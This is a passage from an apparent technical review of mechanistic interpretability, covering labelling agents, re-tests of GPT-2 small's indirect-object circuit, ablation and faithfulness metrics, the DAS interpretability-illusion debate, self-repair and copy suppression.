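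A fairer comparison would give the simpler method as many attempts as the agent. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for vision models, using a baseline that runs ten agents that do not reflect on their results and keeps the label that best predicts the model's behaviour. If a self-correcting agent beats that baseline, extra attempts alone are unlikely to be the reason.

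#### An agent that also tests effects

Most labelling agents test only what makes a component fire. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that writes separate labels for what triggers a feature and what the feature causes, along with an explanation of how the two relate. It revises them for up to ten rounds and keeps the versions from the best round.

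For the trigger, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. The label passes if at least 80% of each set behave as predicted. For the effect, the agent amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. The score is

output score = (increase covered by the label − decrease covered by the label) / total increase

Suppose amplification raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1.5. The label "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it gets 5/6, or 0.83. The broader label "adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it gets (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. Both results are above the pass mark of 0.5. A language model also rates the explanation of the relationship from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 passes.

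The number of features in Gemma-2-2B that passed on all three counts rose from 20 of 250 before revision to 200 afterwards. Most of the improvement was in the labels for effects, whose average score rose from 0.33 to 0.70. The trigger labels were already good, and the share of prompts that activated the feature as predicted rose from 87% to 94%.

Again, the same measures were used to guide the search, choose the best round and produce the final result. The 80% figure also falls to 50% if the pass mark for triggers rises from 80% to 90%, and to 16% if the explanation needs a rating of 5.

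Liu and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check the grades, and it agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on effects and 80% of those on explanations. Two of the researchers also rated the explanations for 40 features without seeing the agent's scores, and agreed with 95% and 92.5% of its pass decisions. These checks make it less likely that the original grader passed its own labels too easily. They are less useful for ruling out labels that passed by luck, because the second model judged the same evidence that the agent had used to select its labels.

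A more independent test used the labels for a practical task. The team took 500 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's writing by amplifying features. A language model read DAFI's labels and scores and predicted which features would steer well. Selecting features this way gave steering results 23% better than using all 500, averaged over different numbers of features kept. This is good evidence that DAFI's output is useful, but the labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the language model also saw the scores.

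Among 215 features whose trigger and effect labels both passed, 71% had two labels with different meanings. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection. The exact share is uncertain because the two human raters agreed on how trigger and effect were related for only 70% of the 40 features they rated. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, roughly 45 times as many as InterpAgent.

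#### Agents for circuits

More experiments do not always produce better labels. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of six published circuits did. The agent averaged 14 tool calls over four or five rounds per component. When the same model instead received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its labels in one step, it matched the descriptions published by human researchers about as well as the agent did. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that stronger models usually proposed well-grounded hypotheses but often failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run.

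Published descriptions don't depend on an agent's search, but they have other weaknesses as a standard. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the six analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. An agent can also be marked down for a correct answer. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When the team checked the head on 150 passages from the Pile, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

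## Does a circuit that reproduces a model's successes explain how the model works?

Researchers also keep revising published circuits. The best-documented case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the circuit behind this prediction, and other teams have since tested that description in several ways.

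### The task and the circuit

Researchers call the task *indirect object identification* because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John is the subject, and his name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on 99.3% of them.

They proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

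1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

According to their account, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of this work, each at a particular position in the sentence.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
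| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, on the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
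| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

These labels have better support than most of the neuron labels in earlier sections because they come from interventions. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching one set of connections at a time. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

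### Measuring faithfulness

To test the circuit as a whole, the team ablated all the other attention heads and measured how well the model still did the task. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. The *logit difference* is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Faithfulness is then

faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the full model

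The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was about 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

The result depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Wang and colleagues used averages (*mean ablation*) over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages keep what the prompts have in common, including the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but lose which names appear and whether one repeats. *Resample ablation* instead uses activations from a single such prompt.

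Wang and colleagues did not treat 87% as proof. They built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, whose logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By this measure it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, even though it lacked heads that affect the model's answer.

They therefore added a test of *completeness*. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. So the original paper already contained evidence that the circuit was incomplete.

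### Prompts in which both names repeat

The three-step algorithm should fail if the example also mentions that Mary was happy before it mentions John giving the drink. Both names then appear twice, so step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the model and the circuit on prompts like this, and on longer ones in which the right name appears three times.

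| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeats | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names appear twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When both names appear twice, GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the other about 89% of the time, according to Nainani and colleagues. This figure seems to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, not a count of right answers. Wang and colleagues counted right answers on similar prompts of their own and found that the model ranked the right name higher in 77% of them. Both results are much better than the algorithm predicts.

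The circuit's faithfulness of 2.586 means that it favours the right name far more strongly than the model does. This counts against it as an explanation, because it must be leaving out something that lowers the model's confidence.

The extra success comes from the test procedure, which in effect marks "John" as the wrong name through its choice of position. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". Everywhere else, the test replaces their output with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that "John" is a repeat, but no such signal for "Mary". They steer the name movers away from "John", and the circuit answers "Mary".

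Both signals get through in the full model, where one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, the same head favours "John" by more than two to one.

The heads largely kept their roles. The attention of most heads in the circuit changed by less than 0.05 between the original prompts and the new ones. When Nainani and colleagues applied the original circuit-finding method to the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when both names appear twice and 20 when the right name appears three times. These circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.765 and 0.778. In the revised account, the model detects both repeated names and partly suppresses both, which explains its lower confidence in the answer. How the model then chooses between them is less clear. One previous-token head attends mostly to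 whichever name came first, and the model does better when that is the right name.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, are less optimistic about how well circuits carry over to new prompts. They made variants of the task, for example with three people instead of two, and had a program find a separate circuit for each. They tested these circuits on each other's prompts. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of circuits worked in only one direction, and the other pair worked in neither.

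The two results are compatible. The original circuit also fails on Nainani and colleagues' prompts, even though the circuit that works there has the same heads and only 10 more connections. When a circuit fails on new prompts, it may therefore be missing only a few connections, or the model may be using a different mechanism.

Rai and colleagues also found that one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A score of 0 means no better than a model with every component ablated. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. An investigator could not tell from these scores that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

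### The model's errors

Faithfulness is an average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked separately at the 884 prompts out of 100,000 that the model gets wrong. A program that always chose the name that appears once would agree with the model on 99.1% of the 100,000 prompts but reproduce none of its errors. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works the way the model does.

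Zhang and colleagues measured *correct agreement*, the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and *error agreement*, the share of its wrong answers that the circuit also gives. They tested the published circuit and circuits found by three search programs (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning).

| Circuit | Faithfulness (mean ablation) | Correct agreement (mean) | Error agreement (mean) | Correct agreement (resample) | Error agreement (resample) |
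|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

(This version of faithfulness adjusts for how well the model does with everything ablated, so 0.956 is not directly comparable with 87%.)

With only two names to choose from, tossing a coin would reproduce half of the errors. The published circuit reproduced 15.2%, so it behaves more like a program that always gets the task right than like GPT-2 small. All three search programs searched for circuits that match the model's full range of predictions, including its wrong ones, but the circuits they found still missed most of the errors under mean ablation. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the most errors, with about 16 times as many connections as ACDC's.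 Under resample ablation, the published circuit reproduced more errors but fewer correct answers, so some of the improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes in general.

#### Are the errors just close calls?

One objection is that circuits may miss the model's errors because those errors tend to be close calls. If the model scores two names almost equally, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the answer even when the circuit has the right mechanism. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by pairing each error with a correct answer that was about equally close. This made little difference for the published circuit under mean ablation, which still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG under resample ablation, the gap fell from 46 percentage points to 22. Close calls explain some of the gap, but not all of it for any circuit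 on this task.

The objection is stronger for some other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. It reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers that the model chose by margins as narrow as those of its errors, so the circuit was unreliable on close calls whether or not the model was right. Some circuits do about as well on errors as on correct answers. In a small model that predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation.

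#### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the published circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position, and searched for a small set that would reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. They selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% (32 of 225) to 75.1% (169 of 225). Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, or 106 answers.

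The result held on new prompts, so the additions do not merely fit the text used in the search. Random additions with the same structure reached between 17% and 41% error agreement, so a larger circuit alone does not explain the result. A general tendency to choose the repeated name does not explain it either, since adding one to the original circuit raised error agreement to only 20.4%. The loss in correct answers may be somewhat larger than the main test suggests. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the team had set for the search.

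The repaired circuit also gives some idea of why the model makes these errors. The three-step algorithm does not use the object that John gives to Mary, but some of the added heads carry information about it. The team replaced this information with what the same heads would carry if the object were a snack, which corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the change but held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, though the experiment does not show which property of the object matters.

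Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters. In their 300 prompts, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of those about "the keys" and 7.5% of the others. They counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, so some failures may not involve a wrong name. One sparse autoencoder feature, labeled as about cryptographic keys, fired almost only on the "keys" prompts and looked like the cause. Ablating it did not help, and accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

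### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then tested the published circuit in several reasonable ways. Its faithfulness was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and lower when they ablated heads at every position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The original hypothesis was that specific connections matter at specific positions, and the combination that best matches it gave a median score well above 100%.

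Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the faithfulness score. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of about 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

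Miller and colleagues argue that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology," because the choice of ablation changes what a circuit has to do. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit also has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

They demonstrate this with a tiny model whose algorithm they knew in advance. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three search programs had seemed imperfect on this model because researchers ran them with resample ablation but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires.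 All three were perfect when compared with the circuit that resample ablation requires.

If different ablations define different tasks, a low score under one of them does not refute a circuit. But a score should at least rank circuits sensibly, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that it may not. They swapped some components of published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They then scored each altered circuit and the original on how closely their predicted probabilities matched the model's. For the indirect object task, the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers scored better in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation, 33.9% under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.

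On a task about comparing years, zero ablation ranked 55.6% of pairs of circuits wrongly, compared with 1.7% for mean ablation, so it is not generally safer. Geng and colleagues used resample ablation to decide which circuit was really better, so the comparison favours that method. Their standard also counts all answers together. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99.00% of new prompts, about what the rule "choose the name that appears once" would achieve.

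In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the task with everything else set to zero, penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task coexist in the model. A more cautious reading is that the model contains many sets of connections that can do the task alone, since the search selected them for that ability. On either reading, reproducing the model's successes does not identify a single mechanism.

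### Which parts of the original verdict stand

The labels for the main groups of heads have held up best. *MURANO* (2026), which describes software for running interpretability experiments, repeated some of the original tests. The three name movers and the two negative name movers again had the strongest effects on the answer, in the expected directions. In a test of copying, the name movers' output favoured the right names in 96% to 100% of cases. This test measures what a head tends to do with a name, so it does not prove that the head copied the answer on a particular prompt. But together with the results on repeated names, the test is good evidence that the labels describe stable roles.

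The three-step algorithm reasonably summarizes how GPT-2 small gets the right answer when only one name repeats, but it does not cover prompts where both names repeat.

Even the original prompts may need more than one explanation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. One of the name movers appears in both groups but receives different signals. When the right name comes second, as "Mary" does in the example, the signal seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive, not conclusive.

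The 26 heads do not fully explain how the model chooses a name. The 63 additions show that other heads, and some of the same heads at other positions, help determine the answer when the model is wrong. The original study also left the model's layers of neurons in place, and when the team ablated all but the first of those layers, the model could not do the task. What those layers contribute was an open question in 2022, and none of these re-examinations fully answers it.

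## Can an intervention that works still mislead?

Researchers usually guard against misleading correlations by intervening on a component, but interventions can mislead too. If changing the component changes the output as expected from its label, the model seems to use the component in the way the label describes. However, a patch can produce the expected change through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and an ablation can have little effect even though the component matters. Either result can also be an average that fits few of the inputs.

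### Patching along a direction

Patching a whole component transfers everything it carries. To isolate one concept, researchers often patch along a single direction in the component's activations. If v is a direction of length one, patching from input A into a run on input B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

where h_A and h_B are the component's activations on the two inputs. The amount of v becomes what it was on A, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was on B. A method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds v by training. It adjusts the direction until the patched model gives the answers that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

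*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden neurons. The network receives a number x, sets its hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second has one but is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

Suppose an investigator patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x' = 5 into a run with x = 1:

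1. The amount of v is 5/√2 in the first run and 1/√2 in the second, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Adding that much of v adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden values.
3. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

For any x and x', the hidden values become ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x) and the output is exactly x'. The patch has the same effect as patching the third neuron, but doesn't change that neuron. It works because the first neuron differs between the two runs, and the patch turns half of this difference into activity in the second neuron. Patching the first two neurons completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

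Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. They call the result an illusion because the patch seems to locate x in two neurons that play no part in computing the output.

### Two cases in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers mainly by signaling whether the repeated name came first or second. The team used DAS to find a direction for this signal among the layer 8 neurons, which lie between the two groups of heads and which Wang and colleagues had found made no significant contribution. For comparison, the team also searched the residual stream after layer 8.

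| What the team patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

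A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, and a negative fall means it prefers the right name more strongly than before.

The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output. The direction in the neurons depends heavily on those dimensions, and patching all the neurons together has no comparable effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything, so the team removed whatever the name movers' attention could not read.)

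The test prompts used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. The team found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is poor evidence that the layer learned anything about names.

The second case is about how the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts. DAS found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons in the layer did almost nothing.

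Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by slightly changing one layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35, they closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention scored less than 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them, and a successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

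The paper recommends searching for directions in the residual stream, where all information has to pass, and advises against relying on the final output alone. An investigator can patch the whole component, patch only the connected part of the direction, and compare how much the inputs differ along each part. They can also test the direction on ordinary text and trace which components write to it.

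### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects follow from distributed representation, in which a network stores a concept across many neurons. Differences between inputs then spread along many directions, including some that later layers ignore. Nothing keeps a concept out of the ignored directions, so even a correct direction will often have a disconnected part.

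They demonstrate this with the third neuron in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1). The disconnected part is therefore (0, −0.4, 0.8) and the connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the connected part alone raises it only to 1.8. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect and so fails the test.

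The 80% loss depends on whether the connected part is rescaled to length one before patching. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, while Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length. A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this network it removes the loss, because the output becomes exactly 5. However, the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the third neuron. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction here, so the broader objection still holds.

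It is also unclear which units to use. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output from 1 to −3, a change of −4. Patching along the other two perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), changes it by +4 each, so the three changes add up to the +4 from patching everything. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. On this view, the patch revealed a real copy of x that another part of the network normally cancels.

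Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the axes makes their illusory direction look like the correct one. Their argument about GPT-2 relies on evidence that attention heads and layers of neurons do different jobs. They also expect to find such directions in nearly every layer of neurons between two communicating heads, and they doubt that all those layers contain real signals that happen to cancel.

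Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 results. They consider a 4.2% success rate a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. For example, it would fall by about half if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference for the right name, with odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial loss of confidence even if it rarely changes the answer.

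Their objection to the factual experiment is stronger. The team trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. To pass that test, a direction only has to encode "give the other answer", and such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

The two sides agree that these effects are likely to be common. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name signal, they also found it in the residual stream (70% success), but hardly at all in layer 8's neurons (4%). The two sides disagree about how to interpret a well-supported effect of this kind. Makelov and colleagues would say that the patch misrepresents the model's computation, whereas Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of "latent causal structure". On either view, the patch shows that the direction *can* control the output, but whether the model ordinarily uses the direction is a separate question.

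### Later work on the dispute

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines whether interventions put a network into states it never reaches by itself. The researchers, including Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, found such states with three common methods, one of them a version of DAS. They argue that how much harm this does depends on the claim being made. If later layers ignore the difference from normal states, it does not affect claims about the output. But the difference can also mislead by activating a "hidden pathway".

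One example is a small network that chooses class A if any of three neurons fires. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or second neuron. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs makes the network choose class A for both, but for one of them it does so only through the third neuron, which never fires on natural inputs. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention can produce a third answer in some contexts, which an investigator who tested only the original context would miss.

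Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching a direction learned by DAS with patching the whole state at the same place. They tested 18,221 combinations of a task, a layer and a part of the sentence in six small models. Patching the DAS direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole state in 16,489 of them. In one set of movie reviews, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching the DAS direction had 86%.

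A part can exceed the whole when other parts offset it. For example, +4, −4 and +4 sum to +4, but the two positive numbers alone sum to +8. Similarly, if one direction pushes the output further than the whole state does, the remaining directions must push it back, although this is only approximate in nonlinear networks. DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

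This comparison shows how much of an effect the model itself produces at a given place, but it does not settle the dispute. In the three-neuron network, the disputed patch has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so the comparison would not detect it. It would also flag the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 (140.7% against 123.6%), which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

### When other components compensate

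Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if other components compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it for whole attention layers in factual recall, where removing one layer increases the effect of another.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it using a head's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token:

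self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Someone who looked only at the drop in the logit would underestimate the head's direct effect by more than half. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete.

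Some of this repair requires no other head or neuron to change. Before making a prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that measures its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. For a head in the last layer of a model with no later neurons to respond, if S' is the size after ablation,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

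If the logit is 15, S/S' is 1.02 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. Other causes include neurons that normally erase some of a head's output, and copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that the model is already about to predict.

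"Backup" suggests a spare part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that compensating components are *counterweights*, which already oppose the signal before anyone ablates anything. They tested this by changing the signal gradually. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between two opposite inputs, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite input. Between 1 and −1, a component's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

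contribution = own + γλ

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the contribution is −1 normally and +1 when the signal is removed. An ablation measures only those two values, so the component could seem to have switched on.

In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 tested directions had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence against treating compensation as a switch in those cases, but the other three heads did not fit, and most of the evidence comes from one task.

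The same account explains why an ablation can do more than remove a signal. Suppose a component's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is twice the normal signal for "false". If the two activations were 4.5 and 3.5, setting the component to zero would give a dose of −8, so zero ablation would be a very different experiment on this pair than on the first.

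### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose an investigator amplifies two features on four prompts and measures the change in the model's score for a polite reply.

| Prompt | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| First question | +1 | +5 |
| Second question | +1 | +5 |
| First command | +1 | −3 |
| Second command | +1 | −3 |
| **Average** | **+1** | **+1** |

The label "makes replies more polite" fits feature A on every prompt and feature B on only half of them. Feature B needs a label that distinguishes questions from commands. If feature B's effects were +4, +4, −4 and −4, the average would be zero, and the investigator might discard a feature that strongly affects every prompt.

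Rushing and Nanda found a similar spread when they plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Some heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. The 86% average for "cherished" also combines different results for the two directions of patching. In one training run, patches from positive reviews into negative ones had only 3% of the effect of changing the whole input, so nearly all of the average came from patches in the other direction.

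To find differences in an intervention's effect across prompts, an investigator can plot the result for each prompt and compare groups chosen in advance, such as prompts in which the correct name comes first and those in which it comes second. If investigators find a grouping only after trying many, they need to test it on new prompts. Finding rare prompts on which the effect reverses requires a large sample.

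### What the checks cost

The table assumes that the investigator has already run the original experiment and saved the activations and the result for each prompt.

| Possible error | Tests to combine | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| A patch uses a route that the model normally does not | Patch the whole component; patch only the connected part; look for neurons that fire only under the patch | Two per pair of prompts; the search for unusual neurons needs none |
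| Compensation hides a component's importance | Compare the direct effect with the full effect; repeat the ablation with later components frozen; search for backups | None for the comparison; one per prompt with components frozen; many for the search |
| An average hides opposite effects | Examine each prompt; test any grouping on new prompts | None for the original prompts; two per new prompt |

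Looking for unusual activity is especially useful in the three-neuron network, because the second neuron, which is otherwise always 0, changes to 2. Grant and colleagues suggest this kind of check, but in a large model it could still miss an unusual combination of ordinary activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz's fuller comparison needs at most five patched runs per pair. One run freezes attention, which shows whether the direction works by changing where the model attends.

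Searching for backups takes the most computation. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 runs per prompt. Ahmad and colleagues describe a method by Gong and colleagues that needs fewer runs, for finding components whose ablation has a larger effect once the main components are ablated. For the three name movers, this would take 283 runs per prompt: one with only the name movers ablated, and two for each of the other 141 heads, ablating it once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated too.

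## When has deeper study produced a fuller account?

L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small) turned out to have a more general role than its label suggested. It is one of the heads that compensate when researchers ablate the name movers. Wang and colleagues had called it a "negative name mover" because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. Other researchers had tested models on repeated sequences and used the term "anti-induction head" for any head that lowers the score of the token that would continue the sequence.

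*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found one role that explains both observations. The head mainly lowers the scores of tokens that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. The two narrow tests had each given the model something to copy, a name in one and the next item of a sequence in the other. L10H7 had the highest score of any head in GPT-2 small on both tests.

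### How copy suppression works

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and", and the right next word is "war".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

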